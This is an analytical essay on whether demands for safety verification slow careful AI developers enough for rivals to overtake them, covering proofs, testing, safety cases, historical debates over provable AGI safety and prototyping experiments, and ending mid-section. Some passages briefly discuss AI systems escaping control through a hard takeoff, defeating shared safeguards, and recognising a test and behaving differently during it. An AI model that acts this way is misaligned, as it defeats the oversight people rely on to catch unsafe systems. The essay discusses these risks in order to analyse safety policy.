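# Rapid experimentation in AI research and whether safety verification would let less cautious developers overtake

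## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Much research in artificial intelligence (AI) proceeds by rapid experimentation, in which researchers work in short cycles of building something, running it, and changing it based on what they learn. Safety verification means showing that a system will not cause a stated harm, if possible before it has an opportunity to do so. The two compete for time because a team that is still checking one version is usually not yet running the next. Some researchers and AI companies conclude that a developer that must first show its systems are safe will fall behind one that doesn't have to, and that one company's caution may then do little good, or even harm.

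Suppose two companies build driverless carts for warehouses. Each cart uses a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from data rather than following hand-written rules, to process camera images and output a target speed. The first company's regulator requires a mathematical proof, before any cart moves, that the speed command sent to the motor will always be between 0 and 10 kilometres per hour. The second company's regulator requires nothing. Its engineers can change the network, watch the carts drive and change the network again the next day, while the first company's engineers are still working on their proof. Other things being equal, the second company will have learned more by the end of the month, and by the end of the year it may have the better cart.

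People have made this argument about AI in general at least since the dispute of 2010 to 2015 over provably safe AI. In the post *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Sotala and a co-author expected a team free of the safety constraint to beat one that sought a proof. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability, now make versions of the argument themselves. Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, on 24 February 2026. In it, the company wrote that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026,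 OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman described the company's September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models as "a real competitive cost". They called for shared standards so that caution does not become a disadvantage.

Both companies were referring to safeguards, tests and reviews, which usually require less work from a developer than a mathematical proof. Testing the claim requires keeping these demands separate, and the carts are a small enough example to do that with.

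### What a test shows and what a proof shows

A function, here called *limit*, sits between the network and the motor. It takes the requested speed *r* and returns the speed command, which is 0 if *r* is below 0, 10 if *r* is above 10, and *r* otherwise.

Before writing that function, the engineers built a prototype, a quick, incomplete working version that a team uses to learn what the real system should be. They ran it in an empty hall with the network's output going straight to the motor, and found that the network sometimes output a negative speed when it met an obstacle. Nobody had thought about reversing until then, so the engineers had not seen that the rule needed a lower limit as well as an upper one.

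That rule is the specification, a precise statement, independent of the program, of what a system must or must not do. Here, the specification is that 0 ≤ *limit*(*r*) ≤ 10 for every *r*. A function that returned 0 for every request would meet it, but the cart would never move. A cart that drove into somebody at a constant speed of 10 would also meet it. Writing a specification that captures what people care about is much harder. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of requiring that an AI system never do anything likely to harm a human. Specifying this requires formal definitions of harm and causation, which the paper acknowledges are not easy to formalise in general, although theoretical proposals exist.

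A safety evaluation tests a system on chosen cases for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The engineers choose five requests, −3, 0, 4, 10 and 25, and get back 0, 0, 4, 10 and 10, all within range. If someone had mistyped the upper comparison, so that the function cut the speed to 10 only when *r* was above 12, these requests would give the same answers, but a request for 11 would reach the motor as 11. Even if the engineers had drawn the five requests at random from those the network makes, five passes would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 45%. After 3,000 passes, that upper limit drops to about 0.1%, but it holds only as long as the requests in daily use resemble those in the test.

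Evaluations find real failures, which the developer can then repair, but they miss others. Dalrymple and colleagues recount that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, and that users still found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

Formal verification replaces the sample with a mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, that a system meets its specification in every case the stated assumptions cover. The proof for *limit* has three steps. If *r* is below 0, the result is 0, which is in range. If *r* is above 10, the result is 10, which is also in range. Otherwise, *r* is between 0 and 10, and the result is *r*. Every number falls under one of these cases, so the property holds for all of them. With the mistyped 12, the last step fails because a number that is not above 12 can still be above 10, and the failed step points engineers directly to the error.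 Testing every input instead would be impractical, because the common 64-bit number format has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible bit patterns, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion a second.

The proof holds, however, only if *r* is an ordinary number. The 64-bit format also has a special value, "not a number", which a computer produces when it divides zero by zero, for instance. Both of the function's comparisons are false for this value, so *limit* skips both corrections and passes it on to the motor. The engineers also assume that the compiler and the processor carry out the function as written, that the motor reads 10 as kilometres per hour and not metres per second, and that a cart commanded to go at 10 does not roll faster down a ramp.

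Cryptographers have run into this problem. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for making highly general AI safe, describe communication protocols that researchers proved secure and attackers later broke. The proofs were correct, but their assumptions did not match how the protocols worked in practice. Dalrymple and colleagues include this dependence on assumptions in their definition of a guarantee, which holds relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. They would also accept something weaker than a full proof, such as a reliable upper bound on the probability that the system violates its specification.

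A safety case sets out, step by step, why the available evidence shows that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and presume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. For the cart, the objective might be a maximum yearly chance of serious injury, and the scope might be a flat warehouse floor with trained staff. The argument would be that the cart never exceeds 10 and can stop in time from that speed. The proof about *limit* would be one piece of evidence, alongside brake tests and inspection records.

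A safety case can also contain no proofs. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a current AI model, with the objective of keeping the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. The argument is that the model lacks the abilities to cause such an event, and the evidence comes from evaluations, outside testers and expert judgement. Engineers in fields where failure can kill people keep working on the safety case for as long as the system lasts, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies their practice to frontier AI. So a developer whose regulator demands "a safety case" may have to produce anything from a test report to a long file that includes theorems.

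### The four premises

The claim that verification would let less cautious developers overtake rests on four premises.

1. AI advances mainly through fast experiments.
2. A demand for proof would remove or delay many of those experiments.
3. The delay would exceed the careful developer's lead, meaning the time a rival needs, at its present pace, to reach the leading developer's current level.
4. The demand does not bind the rival, and the rival's overtaking makes the outcome worse.

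The argument needs all of its premises, and each can fail separately. If carts improve mostly because companies buy bigger computers and collect more driving data, slower experiments set the first company back less than it fears. The second premise depends heavily on what the company has to prove. The proof about *limit* fits in a paragraph and holds for any network that feeds into the function, so the engineers can retrain the network every day without changing the proof. If the regulator had instead asked for a proof that the network always requests 0 when a person stands in front of the cart, every retraining would change the network the proof describes, and the engineers would have to write a new proof or find a way to adapt the old one.

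The third premise compares two lengths of time, but whether one company overtakes the other also depends on whether either changes pace in the meantime. The premise applies only to a developer that is ahead. For one that is already behind, the question is how much further behind it would fall.

The fourth premise has two halves, and people who accept that the claim describes the present sometimes want to make the first half false. OpenAI's call for shared standards attempts to bind the rival by agreement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to do it by law. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that, hours before OpenAI's post, he proposed that public agencies or licensed third parties test models and have the power to block their training or deployment. The second half is a judgement about consequences. Anthropic supports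 it by arguing that responsible developers who fall behind lose their ability to do safety research. Someone who thinks any leading developer would behave in much the same way has little reason to accept it. In the warehouse example, it would also matter little that the second company got ahead if it had voluntarily fitted the same limiter but never proved anything about it.

### Where the gate stands

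A gate is a point at which work stops until the developer has shown a stated safety property. It can come before each experiment, before a large training run, or before release, and its position matters a great deal to the second premise. Suppose the cart company tries 200 versions of its network in a year, gives four of them a long training run and releases one, and each proof takes two working days. A gate before each experiment then requires 400 working days of proof, but a year has only about 250. A gate before each long run takes eight days in total, and a gate before release takes two. These figures are invented, but research that tries many things and keeps few will follow roughly the same pattern.

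Counting days understates the effect of the earliest gate. More staff could do the 400 days of work in parallel, but every engineer would still wait two days for an answer that used to come the same afternoon. Engineers may never try ideas that seemed worth an afternoon but don't seem worth a proof. The gate would also forbid some experiments outright. A team often runs a system to find out what it does, and may not know enough before the run to write the specification, as the engineers with the reversing cart did not.

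No frontier developer is known to demand proof at this level. The closest existing practice is a security check on individual jobs. OpenAI imposed one in 2026 after a containment failure in July involving the AI platform Hugging Face. It paused research-cluster work in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then assessed each workload before it resumed, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The stricter security rules brought significant costs and delays to frontier research. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe an older proposal for review boards, modeled on those that oversee medical research at universities, which would examine research projects and could restrict or ban them.

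A safety gate before a large training run does not stop small experiments. According to Help Net Security, in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) on hold while smaller runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, would require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Amodei's proposal includes a related gate, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more capable model to build its successor. How much such gates slow research depends on how much researchers can learn from small runs. If some behaviour appears only at full scale, researchers can study it only through the large run, which the gate stops.

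The second premise is weakest for verification at release, because the experiments have already been run and the next ones can continue internally. Developers' own policies schedule many of their evaluations at this stage. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares early policies, which typically provide for evaluations before deployment, as well as during training and after deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review between research and use by the company's own staff, and another before outside users get access. It acknowledges that its requirements slow model releases. A late release can still affect research, because the developer loses revenue and whatever it would have learned from customers. The single proof required at release may also be the hardest to produce, since it has to cover the finished system when used by people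 outside the company.

A release gate disrupts research the least, but it also offers the least protection against harm during research. It would not have prevented OpenAI's containment failure in July, which arose before any release.

Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. The best evidence for the first would be measurements of how much progress in AI research came from ideas that researchers found by trying things, and of what happens to results when they can run fewer experiments. Evidence on the second includes controlled comparisons of teams that prototype with teams that specify first, records of the labour that finished proofs took, and the limits of what anyone can yet prove about neural networks. The third needs dates that show how long safety delays at frontier developers lasted and how far behind their rivals were. Law and agreements between companies determine whether a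 demand binds the rival. Whether overtaking makes matters worse is largely a question for theory, mathematical models of races and laboratory experiments with human players. Company statements deserve some care, since OpenAI put no figure on its "real competitive cost" and has an interest in rules that would slow its rivals as well. The delays on record also come from reviews and security work rather than demands for proof. If a review alone uses up a developer's lead, a harder demand at the same stage would probably do so too, but a developer that keeps its lead through a review might still lose it while producing a proof.

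## The theoretical argument over proving before building

AI researchers were arguing about whether to prove before building decades before any company worried that doing so would lose it a race. In 1986, Partridge and Wilks complained in *Does AI have a methodology different from Software Engineering?* that many of their colleagues were trying to meet a standard borrowed from software engineering that the subject matter of AI made impossible. They thought that people who insisted on a complete specification would never build some kinds of AI at all, which is a more serious problem than being overtaken.

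### Three methods and two conditions

Partridge and Wilks called the borrowed standard SPIV, for Specify-Prove-Implement-Verify. The programmer specifies exactly what the program must do, proves that the chosen method does it, turns the method into code and verifies the result. Few working programmers went that far, so Partridge and Wilks also described a weaker version, SAT, for complete Specification And Testability. SAT drops the proof but still requires a complete specification written in advance, and someone must be able to tell whether the result of every run is right or wrong.

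They preferred RUDE (Run-Understand-Debug-Edit), which they regarded as the classic method of AI. The programmer writes something that runs, works out why it behaves as it does, fixes it and repeats the process. The aim is a program that does its job adequately. They pointed out that a sentence can have several more or less reasonable readings in its context, so it is a mistake to demand a single correct one.

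The warehouse cart needs both kinds of work. The speed limiter suits SPIV, but the network that detects people in camera images doesn't even suit SAT, because nobody can specify in advance every way a person might appear in them.

Adding a prototype does not turn SPIV into RUDE. Developers of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, were already building a prototype before specifying and implementing the real system. Partridge and Wilks approved of exploring a problem with a running program, but they doubted that one exploration would teach anyone enough to write the full specification.

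In their account, SPIV works only under two conditions. First, the set of behaviours wanted from the program must be decidable, meaning that a fixed procedure can check whether any candidate belongs to the set and always finish with a yes or no. The even numbers are a decidable set, as are the speed commands between 0 and 10. Second, the program must be open to proof.

Partridge and Wilks used natural language as their main example of behaviour that isn't decidable. They argued that however good a linguist's rules for picking out the meaningful sentences of English are, somebody in everyday conversation will say something that the rules exclude and that listeners still understand. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky were trying to write grammars that marked out a decidable set of sentences, and Partridge and Wilks wanted AI researchers to stop importing that approach. On openness to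 proof, their evidence was that nobody could point to a basic AI program that people trusted because someone had proved it correct.

The argument about language is an observation about how people talk, not a theorem. A proof also does not require the property to be decidable. Programmers can prove that a compiler preserves the meaning of every program it translates, although no procedure can decide in general whether two programs mean the same thing. But a proof does need a precise statement of the property, and nobody has one for what makes a sentence meaningful.

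A bigger limitation is that Partridge and Wilks were asking what it would take to specify everything a program should do, while a regulator concerned with safety can ask for much less. Proving that a translation program never sends a user's text to another computer requires no theory of meaning, although proving that it never insults anybody would, since the same words can be an insult from one person and a joke from another. So their argument is strong against demanding proof of correct behaviour in an open-ended task, but has little force when the demand is for proof of a narrow property.

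They acknowledged that their own alternative, RUDE, was hacking in the form programmers practised, and they listed techniques it still lacked, including a way to infer a program's structure from its behaviour and a way to stop a program from getting more disordered with each change. A version that produced reliable, comprehensible and maintainable software was "not close at hand", but they thought it worth seeking because there might otherwise be no AI software.

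### What a proof is worth

Partridge and Wilks were resisting a case for proof that came largely from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. In *The humble programmer* (1972), which they quote, he wrote that the only effective way to raise confidence in a program significantly was to give a convincing proof of its correctness. He expected programmers to be designing systems "virtually free of bugs" well before the end of the 1970s. He thought they could do so because they only needed to take on problems that a person can manage intellectually. He called it an article of faith that people can satisfactorily solve only problems whose solutions divide neatly into parts, and he expected many problems that looked intractable to have such solutions.

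Dijkstra wanted the proof and the program to "grow hand in hand". Requiring a complete proof before anyone builds anything is stricter than what he proposed, and so is a mandatory check before every experiment.

Dijkstra's forecast failed. In 1981 David Gries, another advocate of proof, admitted that programmers had applied the formal approach successfully only to small problems, and said he believed they would extend it to large programs over the next ten years. The missed date is evidence against any plan that relies on proof methods being ready on schedule, though it doesn't refute Dijkstra's comparison of proof with testing.

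De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made a different argument against the comparison in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). As Partridge and Wilks summarise it, the history of mathematics suggests that a proof about a program could never be more reliable in principle than a proof in mathematics, and what mathematicians accept as a proof has shifted with the social standards of their time. Much later, a cryptography research assistant gave a small example in the comments under the post Fox wrote with Sotala. A major peer-reviewed journal had published a false theorem, and the error in its proof came to light when a student tried to implement the theorem for a thesis.

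Dijkstra was right that proof is better than testing for any property that can be stated precisely. The five test requests for the cart's speed function missed an error that the proof caught. De Millo and his co-authors were also right that a proof does not provide certainty. Computers now do much of the checking, which removes most of the risk that a tired reader will miss a wrong step. But a computer cannot tell whether a specification matches what its author meant. People still have to settle that by reading and arguing, and a developer that must give a regulator a proof has to allow time for it.

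### Goertzel's case for learning from early systems

The argument returned with higher stakes around 2010. The Singularity Institute, a small organisation later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a provably safe design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at or above human level across many domains. Ben Goertzel, who worked on the open-source AGI project OpenCog and had once held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute, objected in an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

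Goertzel gave the name "Scary Idea" to the institute's view that anyone who progresses towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably bring about the end of the human race. He could find no clear written argument for this, so he put one together himself from four claims. The first is that most possible minds would not care about people. The second is that human values are fragile, so a rough copy of them in a machine may not be good enough. The third is that an AGI past some level of intelligence is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that people cannot stop it, which is called a hard takeoff. The fourth is that a hard takeoff from a design not proved safe would probably end badly. Goertzel found the first claim reasonably plausible and agreed much less with the rest.

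Goertzel also doubted that anyone could produce the proof, because a proof describes a mathematical computer, whereas a real one obeys physical laws that scientists keep revising. Everyday notions of safety are also too vague to turn into the precise goal that a proof would need. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might lead to provable safety. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe it as a wrapper around another AGI system that accepts only changes it predicts will serve the system's original goal better, so that the system either keeps its goal or stops acting. Goertzel said GOLEM needed far too much computation to be practical. He suspected that any highly intelligent system on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable.

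Some of these doubts are stronger than others. The point about physics applies to every proof about a bridge or an aircraft, and engineers deal with it by stating their assumptions. The point about vagueness is much harder to answer, for the same reason as in the example of the insulting translation. Unpredictability matters less than Goertzel implied, at least for narrow properties. The proof about the cart's speed, for instance, doesn't depend on predicting the network.

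His alternative was to build early, limited AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and household robots, and to study their ethics as well as their abilities. Researchers would form a theory from the results, and humanity would then decide together whether to go on, pause, or do something else. Goertzel recognized that this plan depends on early systems not undergoing a hard takeoff, since researchers would discover that danger too late to run another experiment. He thought a takeoff very unlikely before some system had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He also considered the harm of waiting, since people die every day of diseases that AGI might help to cure.

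Two years later, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) gave up on guarantees and looked for ways to improve the odds of friendly AGI. They thought a proof would probably need large advances in several branches of mathematics, and that if it depended on the system's surroundings, it would also need a formal description of them. They wanted AGI software and theories of AGI ethics to advance together, slowly enough for researchers to revise their ideas at each stage.

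They advised starting serious AGI development sooner to keep its pace measured, which they admitted was somewhat ironic. Hardware, programming languages and algorithms keep improving, so the same design takes longer to build today than it would in ten years. With an early start, more of the learning happens while development is still slow, before people with little concern for ethics can rush ahead by brute force. This works only if AGI research doesn't itself change how fast the tools improve. If promising early systems attract money for better hardware, an early start also makes fast development possible sooner.

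Goertzel and Pitt had little hope that laws would restrain rival developers. They expected that once an achievement made human-level AGI look close, a few countries might ban the research, but others would continue it for the economic benefits. They also thought outsiders would find AGI research harder to detect than nuclear testing. They feared that a ban many countries broke would move development to places less concerned with safety. This was a political judgement, and they had no case of AI regulation to test it against.

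### The odds that Fox and Sotala compared

In 2013, Fox and Sotala focused on the race to build AGI. People at the Singularity Institute had told them that safety research would give the institute an advantage, because working out a safe design forces a team to settle fundamental questions that any AGI builder must settle. Fox and Sotala replied that a theory of ideal intelligence leaves most of the building still to do. They pointed to AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfect agent, which researchers had implemented only as toy systems. A real machine would need shortcuts, and the proof would then no longer apply to it. The institute would need imperfect, practical protections in any case.

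They put their preference in numbers. Given only a 10% chance of achieving 100% safety, they would rather take a 40% chance of achieving "a 40% promise of safety". If the last phrase means a 40% probability that things go well, the comparison is

- proved design: 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10
- imperfect measures: 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

The imperfect measures score higher, but Fox and Sotala gave no basis for any of the figures, and the ranking is sensitive to those figures. If the chance of getting them to work stays at 40%, the imperfect measures must provide more than 25% safety to score above 0.10. The calculation also counts every failed attempt as a total loss.

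The calculation also leaves out the race, unless the 10% already allows for it. If heuristic teams are likely to finish first, as predicted in the post, the value of the proved design has to be multiplied by the chance that it is ready in time. If that chance is one in five, the value falls from 0.10 to 0.02. Imperfect measures lose less of their value if they are late for a particular race, since a rival can add them to its own system.

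Fox and Sotala accepted that the institute could be right in one case. If a heuristic AGI were 99% certain to run out of control immediately, it would have a 1% chance of going well, and even a 10% chance of a proof would be ten times better. But they wrote that an intuitive estimate of "99%" really means "70%", which would leave a 30% chance of going well and make the heuristic AGI the better choice again. Their disagreement with the institute therefore depended on a probability that neither side could measure.

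### Yudkowsky's compounding argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied in the comments under Sotala's post that the institute was not seeking perfect safety. He was worried about an AGI that rewrites its own code, perhaps a billion times. If each rewrite carries even a small independent risk of corrupting the system's goals, eventual failure becomes almost certain. He thought it might be possible to remove the risk from each rewrite, because a computer chip is a highly deterministic environment where exact methods can work.

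If each change fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of making *n* changes without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 0.1% risk per change, the chance of making 10,000 changes without a failure is about 0.005%. Raising that chance to 40% requires a risk per change of no more than about one in 11,000, or about one in a billion for Yudkowsky's billion changes. Anyone who promises a 40% chance of safety for a system that will rewrite itself that often is claiming either to have reached such a figure or that the failures are not independent and equally likely.

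They may well not. The figures below are invented, and each row after the first changes one assumption.

| Risk of corrupted goals | Chance of 10,000 changes without lasting failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1% at every change, independently | 0.005% |
| Starts at 0.1% and halves after every 100 changes | 82% |
| 0.1% at every change, but checks catch and undo 99 failures in 100 | 90% |
| One design in ten carries a 1% risk at every change, and the other nine carry none | 90% |

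In the last row, the average risk at the first change is still 0.1%, because a tenth of 1% is 0.1%. The outcome is very different because the uncertainty is about whether the engineers have a bad design, which fails early, or a good one, which never fails.

Yudkowsky specified risks that were "conditionally independent", so this row doesn't contradict him, and it comes close to what he wanted a proof to do. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a design that follows the same principle, the Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite furthers its goals. The remaining risk lies in what all the proofs share, such as the statement of the goals or the model of the hardware. Someone who is 90% sure of those shared assumptions can be about 90% sure of the whole series of rewrites, whether it has ten thousand steps or a billion. But the machine would also preserve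 any mistake in its original goals.

Commenters in the thread also disputed the idea behind the third row, that safeguards could catch a failure in time. One argued that several fallible safeguards must be better than one unless they always fail together. Another thought that a superhuman system would find a weakness they all shared. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time fail together 1% of the time if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they share the same weakness. Yudkowsky accepted tripwires as a fallback that might reveal an unsafe approach early enough for its builders to abandon it, but he thought it suicidal to correct the problem and carry on.

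He supported this by reasoning about how such systems would behave and offered no data. He also offered no data for his claim to have seen many safety ideas that their authors gave a 40% chance of success and that he knew had none. He argued more convincingly that people who are content with 40% may never examine an idea closely enough to find its fatal flaw. That is a reason to distrust the 40% estimate, but it doesn't show that the chance is zero.

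In 2015, Sotala and Yampolskiy sympathized with both sides. They thought that checking whether a change to an AGI's code preserves a goal such as respect for human values was so open-ended that it "might even prove impossible". But they still called formal verification the only way to be highly confident that a system is safe, and concluded that researchers should at least try it.

Arithmetic supports the claim that testing would not be enough for a machine that rewrites itself without supervision. A 90% chance of surviving a billion independent changes requires a failure risk of about one in ten billion per change. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 30 billion representative trials with no failures. The requirement is far less extreme for a system that people change a few times a year and can withdraw, so "only" is too strong a word. If both of their judgements hold for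 the self-rewriting machine, its builders must either accept less than high confidence in it or not build it.

### From alchemy to trained networks

None of these authors was writing mainly about deep learning, the method that came to dominate AI. In deep learning, a neural network with many layers adjusts itself to examples, and its developers find out afterwards what it can do. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, a major machine learning conference, for an older paper he had written with Ben Recht. In his speech, he said that machine learning had become a form of alchemy. He complained that researchers did not know why some algorithms work and others don't, and that they had no rigorous criteria for choosing one design over another. According to *AI researchers allege that machine learning is alchemy* (2018), the audience applauded for 40 seconds.

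Rahimi had social consequences in mind. Synced (2017) quotes him as wanting to live in a society whose systems rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge". In a follow-up, *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht explained that they meant "alchemy" as a description of a method that produces practical results, not as an insult.

Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, found Rahimi's criticism insulting and wrong. In his reply, *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he agreed that understanding is good but argued that inventing new methods is another important goal, and that engineering has almost always come before theory. A forum thread, *NIPS 2017 videos (if anybody is interested)*, preserves his examples: telescopes came before the theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. Synced reports that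 he also blamed attitudes like Rahimi's for the neglect of neural networks in the 1980s and feared it could happen again.

LeCun's history is good evidence that people can build useful things before they understand them, but weaker evidence that they can do so safely. Steam boilers exploded and killed people for much of the nineteenth century while engineers learned how to make them. Society could absorb those accidents and learn from them, and Goertzel's plan depends on the same being true of AI accidents.

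A blog post on the exchange, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), compares machine learning with cryptography before its modern theory was developed. That comparison is less comforting because a cipher can seem to work for years while an opponent reads every message, whereas a telescope that gives a sharp image plainly works. An AI system that merely makes mistakes is more like the telescope, but one that can recognise a test and behave differently during it is more like the broken cipher.

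According to *AI researchers allege that machine learning is alchemy*, LeCun also worried that more work on understanding could slow innovation, while Recht wanted both. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) says that the lack of theory forces researchers into a time-consuming search for a suitable network and a delicate process of trial and error. Better theory might therefore make experiments faster, but neither side measured the effect on speed. Rahimi asked for understanding, and developers could have met his request in full without having to prove a system safe before running it.

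The dispute continues. In the conference keynote *Is this really science?*, Kolter (2024) offered "a lukewarm defense of alchemy". Nguyen (2026), writing from Google DeepMind in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, says that testing and monitoring now substitute for understanding in AI, whereas in a field such as aeronautics they build on it. He finds this odd because a neural network consists entirely of mathematics and code, so it is in principle open to exact analysis, though its size and complexity defeat most attempts.

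This change in method supports one half of Partridge and Wilks's argument, because language models learned to handle English from examples, without anyone first marking out the set of meaningful sentences. The other half, their hope for comprehensible software, is still unmet. The U in RUDE stood for Understand, but developers now routinely run a network, measure it and train it again without knowing why it behaves as it does. Partridge and Wilks emphasised that the specification is hard to write, and anyone who demands proof now also faces a program that is hard to read. Nguyen finds that formal verification is either difficult to scale to modern networks or limited to properties that somebody can state precisely. Dijkstra's advice to stick to manageable problems still works for those properties, such as the cart's speed.

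Fox and Sotala's forecast has been right so far, since teams using heuristic methods built today's most capable systems and no provably safe general design competes with them. But this is poor evidence about whether safety verification lets less cautious developers overtake. By their own account, the institute had very few researchers, so it was never a leading developer slowed down by working on proofs. Goertzel can point to OpenAI's containment failure of July 2026, which people survived and which led to tighter controls. He expected early systems to fail in ways people could contain, but this failure does not show that a much more capable system would do as little harm.

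Yudkowsky's arithmetic applies however the system is built, but his remedy needs goals written down somewhere a proof can refer to them, and training leaves no such statement inside a network. The chain of changes he worried about is getting closer to practice as developers use models to help build the next ones. Amodei's proposed waiting period would add a pause at each step of that chain. Testing during the wait could catch some corrupted goals, as in the third row of the table, but how many would depend on whether every round of tests had the same blind spot.

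## Experiments comparing prototyping with specification and formal methods

In *Prototyping Versus Specifying*, Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt (1984) used seven teams of students to test how much time a team loses by writing a specification first, when it can write one, and what it gains in return. When Partridge and Wilks defended the Run-Understand-Debug-Edit method in 1986, they argued about which programs could be specified at all, not about this trade-off.

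### Seven teams and one program

The students were taking a graduate course at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1982. Each team had ten weeks to build an interactive version of COCOMO, a model Boehm had published for estimating the cost of software projects. Four teams wrote a requirements specification by week 3 and a design specification by week 6. The other three wrote no specifications but had to demonstrate a working prototype in week 5. All seven delivered a program with manuals, and the experimenters then rated the products.

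The prototyping teams used about 45% less effort and wrote about 40% less code. *Prototyping and Specifying* (Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage, 1995) gives the averages, along with those of two later teams that mixed the methods.

| | Specifying (4 teams) | Prototyping (3 teams) | Mixed (2 teams, 1990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 584 | 325 | 743 |
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 | 4,786 |
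| Lines per hour | 5.8 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Functionality | 6.08 | 4.78 | 7.17 |
| Robustness | 5.13 | 3.89 | 7.84 |
| Ease of use | 3.25 | 4.67 | 7.00 |
| Ease of learning | 3.71 | 4.89 | 6.00 |

Mathiassen and his co-authors give the rating scale as 0 to 10, but *Specify First or Build First?*, Kwan and Berry's survey of such studies, gives it as 1 to 7. The four ratings add up to 18.2 for both methods, which fits the experimenters' verdict that the two performed about equally. But that sum gives a program's ease of learning the same weight as its protection against crashes and lost data, and somebody concerned with safety would not weight them equally. The specifying teams also produced more coherent designs, with parts that fitted together more easily.

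If the products were equally good, the prototyping teams' 45% less effort would mean they worked about 1.8 times as fast (1/0.55). This is a rough upper limit on how much specifying slowed the other teams, because the prototypers built a smaller product that did less. Per line of code, they were only about 9% faster, though that figure understates their productivity because doing the same job in fewer lines is an achievement. The prototyping teams were also smaller. Two of the three had two members, while three of the four specifying teams had three, so the specifying teams averaged about 212 hours per student and the prototyping teams 139, a ratio of 1.5. The prototypers also had more programming experience, averaging 53 months against 36.

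Some of the saving came from features the prototyping teams decided not to build. According to Kwan and Berry, a specifying team would welcome a proposed feature as "just another sentence in the spec", while a prototyping team would add it only if there was time. The prototyping teams did not finish sooner, since all seven teams worked to the same deadline. The ratio of 1.8 measures labour, and the saving would put a company ahead of a rival only if the company spent the saved hours on its next product.

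Fenton, Pfleeger and Glass (1994), in *Science and Substance*, suggest five questions for judging claims in software engineering: whether the claim rests on data, whether the experiment was well designed, whether the project was real or a toy, whether the measurements suited the purpose, and whether the work went on long enough. Boehm and colleagues had data, and having every team build the same product is better than comparing unrelated projects. But they had only seven teams, which can be divided into groups of four and three in just 35 ways. Even if every prototyping team had used fewer hours than every specifying team, chance alone could produce that result about 3% of the time. The program was also small, and ten weeks is too short to show how much extra work a less coherent design causes later. Most of the students said they would rather maintain the prototyped products, although they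 thought the specified ones were better designed.

The measurements depend on what the teams were trying to do. Fenton and colleagues recall an experiment by Weinberg and Schulman that gave six teams different programming goals. Each team did well on its own goal and poorly on the other five. A team that must demonstrate a prototype in week 5 has a strong reason to work on what people will see in the demonstration, which doesn't include protection against a rare crash.

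### Mixing the two methods

The two later teams, five students in all, built the same product at Aalborg University in Denmark in 1990. They followed Boehm's spiral model, which divides a project into cycles. In each cycle the team sets its objectives, looks for the uncertainties that most threaten them, resolves those with a prototype or a specification, and plans the next cycle.

The mixed teams of Danish students produced the highest-scoring products on all four criteria, but Mathiassen and colleagues warn against comparing the absolute figures. The Danish students had better computers and programming tools and fewer competing courses, worked longer, and helped design the experiment. Two of the three people who rated their products had also supervised them. The more useful finding is that the mixed teams had no obvious weak point, whereas the prototyping teams had scored lowest on robustness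 and the specifying teams on ease of use.

Teams using the same method also differed widely in the Danish results. One team wrote 4.6 lines an hour and the other 9.3, a bigger gap than the one between the two methods in 1982. Kwan and Berry cite a 1965 experiment in which one experienced programmer was 28 times as effective as another with equal experience. With so few teams on each side, one unusually good programmer can make a method look better than it is.

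Mathiassen and colleagues explain the advantage of mixing the two approaches with their principle of limited reduction. When a team simplifies a problem on paper, it becomes less certain that its description fits the world and needs experiments to check. Those experiments produce a mass of new information, which the team needs analysis to put in order. The engineers with the warehouse cart used both, running a prototype before they wrote their speed rule. A regulator could require proof of that rule before the carts go into service without banning the prototype.

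### What 29 commercial projects reported

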